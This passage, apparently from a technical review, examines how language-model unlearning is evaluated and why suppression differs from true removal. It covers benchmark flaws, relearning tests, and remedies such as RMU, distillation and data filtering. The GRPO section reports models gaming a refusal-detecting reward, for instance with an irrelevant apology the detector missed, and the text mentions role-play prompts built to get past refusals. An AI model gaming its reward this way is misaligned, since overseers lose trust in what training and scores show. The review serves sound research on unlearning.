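| TOFU | Truth ratios distributed as in the retrained model | Reference for the main score |
| MUSE | Low word overlap with the articles and answers; membership inference as in the retrained model | Reference for membership inference |
| RWKU | Fewer correct replies to gap-filling items, questions and adversarial prompts | None |
| WMDP | Fewer correct multiple-choice answers | None |

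RWKU and WMDP can show that a developer has suppressed knowledge of a person or a hazardous subject, but not that the model now behaves as if it had never trained on the data. RWKU's adversarial prompts make it a fairly demanding test of suppression. MUSE has a retrained model available but treats lower overlap as better on its two recall scores, without checking whether the retrained model would score as low. TOFU correctly compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, but Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers used its questions without the retrained model and counted any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting.

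They argue that benchmarks affect which methods researchers develop. A benchmark that rewards a model for not giving the answer favours methods designed to block answers over those designed to imitate retraining. A model that refuses every question can bring ROUGE-L close to zero, while a retrained model that guesses sensibly will share some words with the reference answer and score worse.

Multiple-choice tests of unlearning usually take the accuracy of random guessing as the target, but *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) points out that even complete removal of the forget set may not bring a language model's accuracy down to that level. The model may still rule out an implausible option using what it learned elsewhere. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP often overstated success because it did not account for the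 model's free-form answers.

### An improved score and the same answers

TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares two sets of truth ratios, one from the unlearned model and one from the retrained model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives the probability p of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. Forget quality is the base-10 logarithm of p. A perfect match scores 0, and a score of −5 means a difference at least this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 tries.

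In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 8B unlearn 1 per cent of TOFU, which is 40 questions about two authors. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still recited some answers word for word. For example, when asked about the parents of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, it repeated the full original sentence saying they were a florist and a game developer.

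The truth ratio missed this because it uses a reworded answer. The reworded answers had become about as improbable as they were for the retrained model, but the original wording was still very likely. This is the reverse of the squeezing effect, in which the listed sentence disappears and a rewording takes its place. A test with one fixed reference answer can miss either kind of leak, depending on which wording the tester chose.

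When Cho and colleagues used the original answers instead, forget quality fell to −31.05. The size of that drop isn't reliable, because an exact test on 40 questions can't go below about −22.7. They also give no score on the original answers before unlearning, so the figure doesn't show how much gradient ascent achieved. Even −5.03 was a failing score, because it means the two models almost certainly differ. The improvement is misleading mainly when researchers use forget quality to rank methods or report progress.

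Cho and colleagues propose a score that needs no reference answer. They sample 100 answers to each question from the unlearned model and 100 from the retrained one, then measure how differently the two models rate them:

FADE = average of log(p_r / p_u) over the retrained model's answers + average of log(p_u / p_r) over the unlearned model's answers

Here p_r and p_u are the probabilities that the retrained and unlearned models give to an answer. Identical models score zero. Even two models retrained with different random seeds differ slightly, so their score is a realistic target.

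None of the five methods in the experiment came near that target, whether the forget set was 1, 5 or 10 per cent of TOFU. GradDiff and plain gradient ascent moved further from the retrained model as training continued, while NPO and DPO levelled off a long way from it. IHL scored almost perfectly on forget quality after unlearning 10 per cent, but the resulting model only repeated the word "the" when asked what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father did for a living.

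FADE measures how far a model is from the retrained one, not how much it leaks. Suppose three models answer the question about Ortiz's birthplace with the probabilities in the columns below. The first is the retrained model, the second has kept some of the fact, and the third nearly always refuses.

| Answer | Retrained | Leaky | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 60% | 33% | 1% |
| Stavanger | 29% | 16% | 1% |
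| Bergen (correct) | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| "I don't know" | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| FADE | 0 | 0.9 | 8.0 |

The leaky model outputs "Bergen" half the time, yet its FADE score is far better than the refusing model's. That ranking is reasonable for a developer who wants a model that behaves like the retrained one, because the refusing model behaves nothing like it. Dr Hale, who wants strangers kept away from her practice, would need the opposite ranking. A high FADE score after unlearning shows that removal has failed by the retraining standard, but the tester must read the answers to learn whether the model is leaking, refusing or producing nonsense.

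### Why a score can be too low

On the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, the unlearned models had lost ordinary guesses along with the fact. One retrained model, which had never learned the answer, gave a probability of 30 per cent to "a professional videographer" and 15 per cent to "a respected dermatologist in Taipei". The probability of the first answer was about one in 80 billion after NPO and about one in two million after DPO.

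The retrained models also differed from one another. Three of them, trained with different seeds, gave the videographer probabilities of 30, 6 and 0.2 per cent. Cho and colleagues describe the models' answers as similar, and they are similar compared with those of the unlearned models, but a tester who retrains only once could mistake one model's most probable answer for the correct result of removal.

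A model that scores below the retrained one can reveal the fact it was meant to forget. Suppose Ortiz was born in Bergen, one of four possible towns, and unlearning has made the model choose evenly among the other three. Someone who asks 20 times will almost certainly see all three wrong towns and can then infer that the answer is Bergen. A retrained model would sometimes say "Bergen" too, so its answers wouldn't single the town out.

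The same applies to membership inference. In Xu and colleagues' relearning experiments, the attack's AUC on the most heavily damaged Yi-6B model was 26 per cent, far below chance. An attacker who suspected unlearning could reverse the rule and treat the least familiar texts as training data. The AUC would then be 74 per cent, slightly higher than before unlearning.

Unlearning can leave the same sign in image generators. Cho and colleagues tested models that were supposed to forget the style of Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh, using a classifier that checked whether the pictures still looked like the artist's work. When prompted for a Van Gogh, models never trained on his style consistently produced the same wrong style, with wavy brown and blue patterns. Models treated with two of the unlearning methods produced pictures with hardly any style. Both methods scored 98 to 100 per cent for forgetting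 on the classifier, but anyone comparing the pictures produced for Van Gogh with those for another artist could see which artist the developer had removed.

### Text that the forget set taught but doesn't contain

Testing a model only on the forget set can't show whether it has kept something it inferred from that text. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such inferences by computing the same scores on a second set of sentences. They are interested in copyright and safety, where a developer may want to remove everything the model learned from a text. That goal is broader than matching a model retrained without the text, which could have learned some of the same things from other data.

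Their first experiment used a fantasy novel published after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. They fine-tuned the model on this novel, 11 others and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to unlearn the novel. They measured forgetting with a membership inference score. By this measure, the model forgot sentences from the fan fiction less thoroughly the further their internal representations were from the novel's.

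Fan fiction exists for few forget sets, so the team built an automatic substitute:

1. Fine-tune the original model on the forget set.
2. Generate sentences and repeatedly rephrase them, favouring wording that the fine-tuned model finds likely.
3. At each round, alter the sentence to move its internal representation away from those of the forget set.
4. Keep a sentence only if fine-tuning clearly raised its probability, the original model finds it fluent, and it is far enough from the forget set.

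If training on the forget set makes a new sentence more likely, the model has plausibly learned something relevant to that sentence. Jia and colleagues therefore expect a good score to treat 100 such sentences much like the forget set. They tested this on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a novel, toxic comments and hazardous biology as forget sets. Using NPO and RMU gave 18 unlearned models, which they judged on seven scores. For each model and score, they calculated

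difference = (mean score on new sentences − mean score on forget set) / pooled standard deviation

A higher score means less forgetting. A result counted as inconsistent if the difference exceeded 0.5 in either direction, which happened in 77 of 126 comparisons (61.1 per cent).

In 68 of those 77 cases, the new sentences appeared less thoroughly forgotten than the forget set. They appeared more thoroughly forgotten in the other nine, eight of which came from a single score that divides a sentence's likelihood by a measure of how compressible it is. Inconsistent results were much more common when the forget set was the novel (38 of 42) than when it was biology (22 of 42) or the toxic comments (17 of 42).

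Jia and colleagues deliberately looked for sentences on which the scores would fail, and describe them as boundary cases, so these figures don't mean that 61 per cent of unlearning scores are wrong. A more serious problem is that the published comparison covers only the models after unlearning. A language model wrote the new sentences, and the selection favoured fluent ones, so they may have been easier for the models to predict than a novelist's prose even before unlearning. Comparing each score before and after unlearning would have separated that effect from incomplete forgetting.

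The experiment is still good evidence that a low score on the listed text doesn't guarantee a low score on related text. Jia and colleagues also point out that a developer could exploit this gap by publishing results only for favourable sentences, especially where the full forget set has to stay secret, as with biological weapons. They argue that the score should be the worst result across the forget set and related text, even if the unlearning method is at fault.

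### When evasion earns the reward

Some recent methods train a model directly on a score. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question and a program gives each one a reward r. Each answer's advantage is

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + 0.0001)

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, apply this to unlearning with a reward that penalises any mention of forbidden concepts. The model can avoid the penalty by forgetting the concept, refusing to answer, changing the subject or describing the concept in other words.

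*An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez, 2026) compared four rewards to see what behaviour each would produce in training. It used ten people from RWKU, including Tony Blair, Bruce Lee and Karl Marx, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The aim was a model that could discuss the wider subject without giving facts about the person. If asked which martial art Bruce Lee had created, it might talk about martial arts in general.

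GRPO can only strengthen answers that the model already gives sometimes. If all eight answers in a group reveal the fact and get no reward, each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing. The team therefore first trained the models briefly on examples of broader answers. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter model. The second column comes from RWKU, where a larger fall is better. For the last three columns, a separate language model labelled the answers to 60 new questions per person. All figures are medians across the ten people.

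| What earned the reward | Change in RWKU forget score | Leaks facts about the person | Refuses or avoids the topic | Useful on the wider subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forbidden terms | −0.316 | 32.5% | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| No forbidden terms and no refusal | −0.217 | 45.0% | 32.5% | 95.0% |
| A model judge's approval | −0.218 | 1.7% | 82.5% | 98.3% |
| Refusal | −0.261 | 0% | 100% | 6.7% |

The second and third models look equally good on RWKU, but one leaked facts in 45 per cent of its answers and the other in under 2 per cent. The model with the best RWKU score leaked facts in almost a third of its answers. When the model with 7 billion parameters was rewarded for refusing, the share of its answers that leaked facts fell from about 100 to 7 per cent, but its RWKU score fell by only 0.036.

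Some models learned to exploit the program that detected refusals. One model, which was supposed to avoid both forbidden terms and refusals, responded to a question about Karl Marx with a long apology about internet security rules and its duties as an AI. It hadn't answered the question, but the program didn't recognise the apology as a refusal. Another model, rewarded for refusing, answered a question about Marlon Brando's acting with "This method is transformative", which the program counted as a refusal.

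Balbastre and colleagues trained each combination only once per person, so chance differences between runs could affect the comparison. They also had no retrained model for comparison. Their preferred behaviour is a policy for handling questions about a person, and a model that had never read about Bruce Lee would be unlikely to follow it. The results can still show what a score overlooks, because the gap between 45 and 1.7 per cent is much larger than moderate variation between runs would be likely to produce.

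### The limits of model judges

That gap depends on a language model's judgement, as do many of the results that expose weaknesses in word-overlap scores. Unlike ROUGE-L, a language model judge can recognise that "She mainly writes in English" gives the requested fact. But the judge also makes mistakes, and most unlearning studies don't measure how often.

Li and colleagues had a judge rate each reply from 0 to 5 for naturalness and for difference from the original answer. They needed both ratings because the repeated "always" is very different from the original but completely unnatural. To support using a judge, they cite earlier research on rating chatbots, in which GPT-4's judgements matched people's preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But rating a chatbot's reply is a different task from detecting a fact that should have been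 removed. A fluent wrong guess can closely resemble the original answer, and a correct one-word answer may look quite different from it.

Balbastre and colleagues don't report checking their judge against human raters. The judge received the person's name, the question and the model's answer, but no correct answer to compare it with. Its instructions defined a leak as revealing information specific to the person, without specifying whether the information had to be true. An invented film role for Marlon Brando might therefore count as a leak. The judge also couldn't tell a real address from a made-up one for someone like Dr Hale, about whom it would have no information.

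Small leakage rates need caution. With 60 questions per person, a leakage rate of 1.7 per cent is a single answer. A judge that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless answers would produce about the same rate for a model that never leaked. The labels can also overlap. Of the answers from the model trained on the judge's approval, 98 per cent were labelled useful on the wider subject and 83 per cent were labelled as refusing or avoiding the topic, because the judge counted moving to a broader subject as avoidance.

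The team used one language model to give the reward and a newer one to audit the results, so that the audit wouldn't just repeat the first model's judgments. This is a sensible precaution, but both models come from OpenAI's GPT-5 series and their instructions describe similar ideals. If they share a blind spot, training could exploit it without the audit detecting it.

People could label a sample of the answers to show how often the judge is wrong. Running the same judge on a retrained model's answers would give a baseline for lucky guesses and false alarms, so that only the difference between the two models' scores would count as leakage. This works best if the two models write in a similar style, since a judge may make more mistakes on vague or garbled text.

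### How an average hides an uneven result

In the earlier example of Ortiz and France, deleting one sentence about each fact left the model naming Bergen 0 per cent of the time and Paris 94 per cent. The average of 47 per cent is far from both results.

Average leakage can be low simply because most of the forget set is easy to remove. If 90 obscure facts never leak and 10 famous ones leak 94 per cent of the time, the average is 9.4 per cent. A developer who stops training once average leakage falls below 10 per cent would stop there, leaving the famous facts almost untouched.

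Comparing an unlearned model's average score with a retrained model's can still miss uneven removal. Suppose the retrained model gets 20 per cent on each of two topics by guessing, while the unlearned model gets 40 per cent on the first and 0 on the second. Both average 20 per cent, because the unlearned model's under-forgetting on the first topic cancels out its over-forgetting on the second.

Forget quality has a similar weakness, because it pools the truth ratios from all the questions without matching them by question. A retrained model might happen to favour the right answer to five questions out of 40, while the unlearned model still retains the answers to five others. If the two pools contain the same numbers, forget quality is 0, the best possible score. A tester has to compare the models question by question, or at least topic by topic, to notice that the unlearned model has retained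 those five answers.

*Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and found this kind of unevenness when it broke results down by area of knowledge. A model whose overall accuracy suggested successful unlearning could still be proficient in "collection" or "reconnaissance", two stages of a cyberattack. In an experiment on Enron emails, Wei and colleagues tested rare data separately from random data and found differences in privacy risk that a random forget set would have hidden.

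### What a sound test contains

The first requirement is a reference model that never had the information. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* objects that a developer who had a retrained model would not need unlearning, and *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) excludes scores that require a retrained model because they are too hard to compute. This difficulty is a good reason not to retrain for every deletion request, but a developer can test the method in advance on invented people, as TOFU does, using a model that never trained on them as the reference. The invented facts should vary in how often they appear and in how many wordings, or the test will be a poor guide to how the method handles well-known facts. Several reference models trained with different seeds would show how much variation to expect.

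Testers should vary the wording, format and language of the questions, include related facts, and sample answers repeatedly. They should also keep some questions out of both training and the choice of settings. Yüce and colleagues report separate scores for removal, resistance to small changes in the prompt, and remaining ability, because no single score measures all three. But their search for good settings on RWKU used the benchmark's ROUGE-L scores as a substitute that was easier to compute. Such a search may favour settings that suppress the expected words, even if the final evaluation uses better measures. Krishnan and colleagues found that generated answers and probability tests can give conflicting results for the same model, which is a reason to use both.

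Evaluations should report results by topic and show the worst topic beside the average. The worst result is partly due to chance. If each of 20 topics has a true leak rate of 5 per cent and the tester asks 20 questions about each, the worst topic will show leakage of 15 per cent or more in about four tests out of five. Reporting the never-trained model's worst topic in the same way shows how much of this is noise. Asking more questions per topic also helps, because a topic with no leaks in 20 questions could still have a true leak rate as high as 14 per cent.

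If anyone outside the company will be able to download or fine-tune the model, the evaluation also needs a relearning test, in which the unlearned model and a model never trained on the target material get the same further training.

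## Attempts to remove more than the listed tokens

If unlearning fails because it penalises only the sentences on a list, it should work better when the list is longer or when the training acts on something other than sentences. Researchers have tried both. Their results also test this explanation, as long as the researchers look for the knowledge outside the answers they trained against.

### Penalising the model's own likely answers

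Li and colleagues, who found that NPO leaves probability on answers the model already favours, tried to penalise those answers too. They propose two methods, BS-T and BS-S, where BS stands for bootstrapping, T for token and S for sequence. At each position, BS-T gives the listed token a weight of 1 − λ and shares the remaining λ among the k most likely tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. The loss is

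L_BS-T = Σ t(v) log p(v), summed over every token v

where t(v) is the total weight on token v. For Llama 3.1 8B, the team settled on λ = 0.2 and k = 10.

BS-S penalises whole answers. The model writes N confident answers to each question in the forget set, and the developer adds them to that set with a combined weight of λ. The team used N = 4 and λ = 0.6 with the same model.

The table shows a combined score for forgetting, general ability and fluency on TOFU. Higher is better.

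| Model and share of authors to forget | Before | NPO | BS-T | BS-S | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 10% | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1% | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

BS-S closed half the gap between NPO and the retrained model in the first row, and just over a quarter of it in the second. BS-T improved on NPO by only 0.01 to 0.02.

There is a mathematical reason to expect little from BS-T. Suppose a developer penalises every token in proportion to its current probability. The combined push on any parameter is then

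Σ p(v) × (derivative of log p(v)) = derivative of Σ p(v) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. When the ten most likely tokens hold nearly all the probability, the part of the BS-T penalty that covers them almost cancels out in this way. What remains is gradient ascent at 80 per cent of its usual strength.

The step for a likely but unlisted token v makes this more precise. If the top k tokens together have probability P, then

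change in z(v) = +η p(v)(1 − λ/P)

With P = 0.95 and λ = 0.2, the alternative's score still rises, but at 79 per cent of its rate under gradient ascent. It would fall only if P were below 0.2.

Li and colleagues report that the log-probabilities of likely answers fell steadily under both methods. BS-T has a larger effect when the model is unsure, because the top ten tokens then hold less of the probability. When λ is zero, BS-T is identical to GradDiff. Part of BS-T's advantage over GradDiff may come from a weaker penalty, which gives the retain loss more influence. Running GradDiff with its penalty cut by a fifth would show how much of the advantage comes from this.

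The same cancellation would affect BS-S if the model sampled answers according to its current probabilities. BS-S can avoid this by favouring confident answers or reusing answers sampled before unlearning began, but it still covers only the answers it samples. In the earlier example, the model had five equally likely sentences for the capital of France. Four samples would include, on average, about two of the four unlisted ones. Deleting those two and the listed sentence would leave the model naming Paris 88 per cent of the time.

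Sample answers show both progress and damage. When asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, the NPO model still said English, while the BS-T model said the Taiwanese dialect. The BS-S model began a normal sentence but ended it with strings such as "hers-been translation agony". On the Harry Potter books in MUSE, both methods reduced factual recall to zero, below the retrained model's 0.30. Both also scored 0.39 on the model's remaining abilities, compared with 0.69 after retraining.

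Li and colleagues gave their language model judge contradictory instructions on scoring similarity. They described a score of 5 as success but also as identical in meaning to the original answer, which would be a failure to forget, so the judge's scores are hard to interpret. All their experiments examined outputs, so they don't show whether the suppressed facts would return after further training.

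### Adding rewordings to the forget set

A developer can also build a broader forget set before unlearning starts. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces BiForget, which has the model write its own forget set. For a single fact, the model rephrases the listed statement. For a whole subject, such as Harry Potter, it first lists characters and concepts, then answers questions about each. BiForget stops when new answers add little variety.

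BiForget also searches for knowledge that ordinary questions might miss. It collects 1,000 answers to role-play prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. It then has the model write questions and answers on the subject, and keeps 1,000 in which even the least likely tokens have a fairly high probability, which suggests memorisation.

For TOFU, the team compared the official forget set with one that included rewordings. The table shows forget quality for Llama 3.1 8B after it unlearned 1 per cent of the fictitious authors. Forget quality is given as the probability p, not its logarithm, so 1 is a perfect match with the retrained model. OBLIVIATE combines masking with distillation.

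| Method | Official forget set | With rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| OBLIVIATE | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Every method improved, but only OBLIVIATE improved greatly. With 5 per cent of authors to forget, OBLIVIATE reached only 0.21 and NPO 0.10. If missing rewordings were the whole problem, adding them should have helped NPO much more. The model's rewordings may also have been too similar to the originals, since the set stopped becoming more varied after about one round.

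On Harry Potter, BiForget's wider set mainly reduced the damage to the model's remaining ability. With a retain term added to NPO, that ability scored 20.8 after training on BiForget's text and 14.5 after training on the books, compared with 74.5 for the retrained model. Factual recall was about the same with both sets. Without a retain term, NPO reduced recall and remaining ability to zero with either set.

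BiForget took about five hours on one H100 processor to generate the Harry Potter set, which was half the size of the books. It needs no outside model, but it can produce only text that the target model can generate. Xu and colleagues found it less effective for computer security, where the target model had less knowledge to begin with. After RMU, accuracy on that subject was 28.6 per cent with BiForget's text and 26.3 per cent with the official set, where chance is 25 per cent.

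The team tested BiForget with ordinary questions, adversarial prompts and membership inference. The adversarial prompts succeeded less often, which is some evidence that the forgetting extends beyond the training questions, though weaker evidence than a relearning test would give.

### Choosing which tokens to penalise

Other researchers narrow the penalty instead of widening it. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) divides the words in a forget-set answer into unwanted words, such as a birthplace, and general words, such as "was". In one version, ChatGPT labels the words. In another, a small language model, DistilBERT, guesses each word while that word is hidden. A word counts as general if DistilBERT guesses it correctly, since it can be guessed without knowing the private fact.

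Using NPO to remove 5 per cent of TOFU reduced the model's score for general ability from 0.76 to 0.11. When the penalty applied only to the unwanted words, the score still fell by 74 per cent. The model also became worse at predicting the general words, although they were not penalised.

The team therefore added a loss that trains the model to keep predicting the general words, and changed how the penalty works. NPO lowers a token's probability, which training can also achieve by raising the scores of other tokens. The new penalty acts on the unwanted tokens' scores directly:

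L = −(2/β) × average over F of log σ(β × mean(z₀ − z))

Here z is an unwanted token's current score, z₀ is its score before unlearning, and the mean covers the unwanted tokens in one answer. The function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the unwanted scores drop, and no term rewards raising other scores. Zhou and colleagues report about the same forget quality as NPO with much less damage to general ability.

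This penalty would avoid the squeezing effect for the four answers about Lena Ortiz's birthplace, because lowering only the listed answer's score raises the probabilities of the other three without changing their proportions. The model would still name Bergen about 67 per cent of the time, as in the earlier calculation for neutral suppression.

Wu and Zhou, who score tokens by hiding the nouns in the question, give a theoretical argument for selecting tokens. They treat the useful part of each update as signal and the rest as noise. They also assume that updates from important tokens point in directions that remove the knowledge, and that updates from all other tokens are at right angles to those directions. Given that assumption, dropping the other tokens must improve the ratio of signal to noise. But because Wu and Zhou assume that the important tokens' updates reach the knowledge behind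 other wordings, their argument is not evidence for it.

Token selection could help removal indirectly by protecting other abilities, which would let a developer train longer before the model deteriorates. It may or may not also make removal deeper at the same level of damage.

### Scrambling activations

The loss for RMU, the activation-scrambling method in several earlier experiments, has two parts:

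L_RMU = average over forget text of |h − c·u|² + α × average over retain text of |h − h₀|²

At a chosen layer, h is the current activation and h₀ is the activation before unlearning. The direction u is random but fixed, and c sets how far to push the activation along it. On text about the target topic, the first part pushes the activation towards a value unrelated to the text. The second part keeps activations on other text as they were, and α sets its weight.

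RMU's loss contains no particular answer, so unlike NPO, it doesn't depend on a list of wordings. In Li and colleagues' tests, RMU lowered Zephyr 7B's accuracy on hazardous biology from 64 to 29 per cent, but on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only from 58 to 55 per cent. NPO lowered biology accuracy to 27 per cent but cut MMLU accuracy to 44 per cent.

Scrambling activations can still be suppression. Suppose a model has an internal number d that is 1 for text about hazardous biology and 0 for everything else. Training can largely satisfy both parts of the loss by changing the activation to

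h = h₀ + d × c·u

On biology text, a large c makes the added term dominate, and later layers can no longer use the activation properly. But the sum still includes h₀ and everything it contained, so any change that stops d from responding restores the old behaviour at once. Even if training erased h₀ at that layer, the weights in earlier layers could still store the facts. A trigger like d could explain why RMU reacted only to the capitalised "Challenger" in the SUITE benchmark.

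Further training gives stronger evidence. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measures how many steps of training on a mixture of target and other text a model needs to match the performance of one that had learned everything. A model treated with RMU needed no more than 50 steps, while a model whose training data had been strictly filtered to exclude the target material needed 350. Most of the RMU model's recovery must therefore have come from knowledge still in its weights.

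*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found a smaller difference with medical text. To reach the same level, a model with 1.8 billion parameters needed 1.5 times as much medical text after document filtering as after RMU. This difference grew with model size. The two experiments used different models and data. Some medical text may also have remained in documents that the filter let through, which would reduce the amount of text the filtered model needed later.

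A related method, circuit breaking, pushes a model's activations on harmful text to be at right angles to the original ones. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a model with 6.9 billion parameters that had learned about hazardous biology. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly brought back the suppressed knowledge. The same training had no such effect on models that had learned from filtered data, which shows that the text undid the disruption in the circuit-broken model rather than teaching it the biology.

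### Matching answers is not enough

The methods described so far try to make a model behave more like one that never learned the target material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked what would happen if such a method succeeded completely. They trained a small language model (100 million parameters) on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design, which they call the oracle, on only the English text.

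They then trained the first model to copy the oracle's probabilities for every next token on both English and Korean text, a process called distillation. For comparison, they distilled the oracle into a third model that started from random weights. Both copies matched the oracle almost exactly, so anyone testing their outputs on this kind of text would have concluded that removal was complete in each.

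Finally, the team trained all three models on Korean for up to 500 steps. The model that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it, while the copy that started from random weights learned at nearly the same speed as the oracle. The team found the same pattern in an arithmetic experiment, where the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. In each case, the team tried several learning rates and used the one that brought the ability back fastest.

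This is the clearest evidence that a better list of outputs can't solve the whole problem. The oracle's probabilities cover every token at every position, far more than BS-S or BiForget could list, and they include the right amount of guessing. Yet the model trained to copy them still kept something in its weights that made Korean easier to learn. That matters for any model that outsiders can download or fine-tune.

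A language or an arithmetic skill probably depends on much more of the network than a single fact like Dr Hale's address does, and traces of it may be harder to erase. The experiment also used training that starts from the original weights and acts only on outputs, so it doesn't rule out a method that also changes the deeper layers directly.

### Copying the suppressed model into new weights

Lee and colleagues used the result to develop a remedy. A developer first suppresses the unwanted ability with an existing method, then trains a model with random weights to copy the suppressed model's outputs. Knowledge that remains in the old model's weights but never appears in its outputs can't pass to the new model. This made relearning slower after GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt (which pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability). In some cases, the new model learned the ability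 almost as slowly as one trained on filtered data.

The new model still inherits whatever the first model's outputs reveal. If the suppressed chatbot still outputs "Her home town is Bergen", the copy learns that sentence too. It can also learn from a small leftover probability, because it copies the whole distribution instead of only the top answer. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the first model with 62 per cent accuracy on the skills it should have kept and 6.8 per cent on those it should have lost. With MaxEnt, the figures were 80 and 1.3 per cent, and the copy made afterwards resisted relearning better. Distillation therefore deals with hidden knowledge but still needs a method that suppresses the answers well.

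Training a model from random weights costs a great deal, so the team also tried damaging the old weights without replacing them entirely. This version, UNDO, starts the copy from

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

Here θ_suppressed is the suppressed model's parameters, N is random noise and β sets the noise's size. Setting α to 0 leaves the suppressed model unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 gives a new random model. To compare the method with others, the team used α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, which keeps 40 per cent of each weight and adds a little noise. They then distilled until the damaged model recovered at least 95 per cent of its teacher's performance on the retain set, or had gone through the training data once.

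Damaging the model more made relearning harder, but the repair took longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas a perfect filter would have to classify all of it.

The results were weaker on a more realistic model. The team applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B to remove the hazardous biology and computer security knowledge covered by WMDP, then tested the model with seven kinds of further training. UNDO slowed relearning in every setup, but the model scored 4.9 per cent lower on MMLU on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general performance. The team suggests that the distillation was too short, because it used text equal to only 0.015 per cent of the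 original pretraining data.

The method suits a company that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one, because suppressing the unwanted material first adds little to the cost. The company could hold Dr Hale's request until it next distils a model. Any copies of the old model that people had already downloaded would still contain her address.

### Filtering the data before training

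A developer who knows in advance what to exclude can keep it out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did for hazardous biology. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. Their strictest version dropped every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining text. Another version passed some flagged documents to a trained classifier to avoid removing harmless biology. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

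The filtered models showed no loss on unrelated subjects. Their accuracy on hazardous biology was no better than chance when the team asked for answers without showing a list of options. Always picking the longest option scored 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test, so the team removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

They then trained the models on text about hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after their original training. The filtered models did learn some biology, as any model would, but they had to learn it from scratch instead of recovering it.

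Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The filtered models answered questions about a research paper well when the team included its abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every defence failed once the team also trained the models on the subject. A chatbot with web search could likewise read Dr Hale's address from her practice's website, however carefully the company had filtered its training data.

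Filters also mislabel some documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes confining the target knowledge to a chosen part of the network during training, so that a developer can delete that part afterwards even if some labels are wrong. The resulting model needed the same 350 steps as the strictly filtered one to learn the material, but was somewhat worse at general knowledge. A weaker filter did almost as well, at 325 steps.

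*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* filters individual tokens within documents. One version leaves a medical word in the text but doesn't train the model to predict it, and another removes the word. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained with the first version needed 3 times as much medical text as a model treated with RMU to reach the usual level of medical knowledge, and models trained with the second needed 13 times as much. Selecting tokens therefore had a clear effect on the depth of removal when it kept the model from learning the material in the first place.

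*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with suppression during pretraining. In models of up to one billion parameters, this made medical knowledge much harder to acquire through later training than filtering alone did. The suppression may have removed knowledge that the filter let through. It may also have made the models slower to learn medicine than models never trained on it. That would be useful protection against misuse, but it would go beyond removal.

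### Comparing the remedies

The table compares the main tests of each approach. "Further training" means that researchers tried to bring the knowledge back.

| What the method changes | Main tests | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty also covers the model's likely answers | Outputs | Whether the facts return after further training |
| The forget set includes the model's own rewordings | Outputs, membership inference and adversarial prompts | Whether the set covers facts the model rarely states |
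| The penalty covers only selected tokens | Outputs | Whether removal goes deeper or only does less damage |
| Activations on the target text | Outputs and further training | Whether any version erases what earlier layers store |
| The suppressed model's outputs train new or damaged weights | Further training | How well it works for single facts and large models |
| The training data | Further training and facts supplied in the prompt | How well it works for facts scattered across many documents |

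These results are averages over a forget set or a whole subject, so they show little about uneven removal. Even filtering could be uneven. Suppose a filter misses 2 per cent of the relevant pages, Dr Hale's address appears on 200 pages and her patient's phone number appears in one email. The filter would miss about four of the pages with the address and would have a 98 per cent chance of missing at least one, compared with a 2 per cent chance of missing the email. Whether four pages are enough for a model to learn the address depends on the model and the text, but the most widely repeated facts would again be the hardest to remove.
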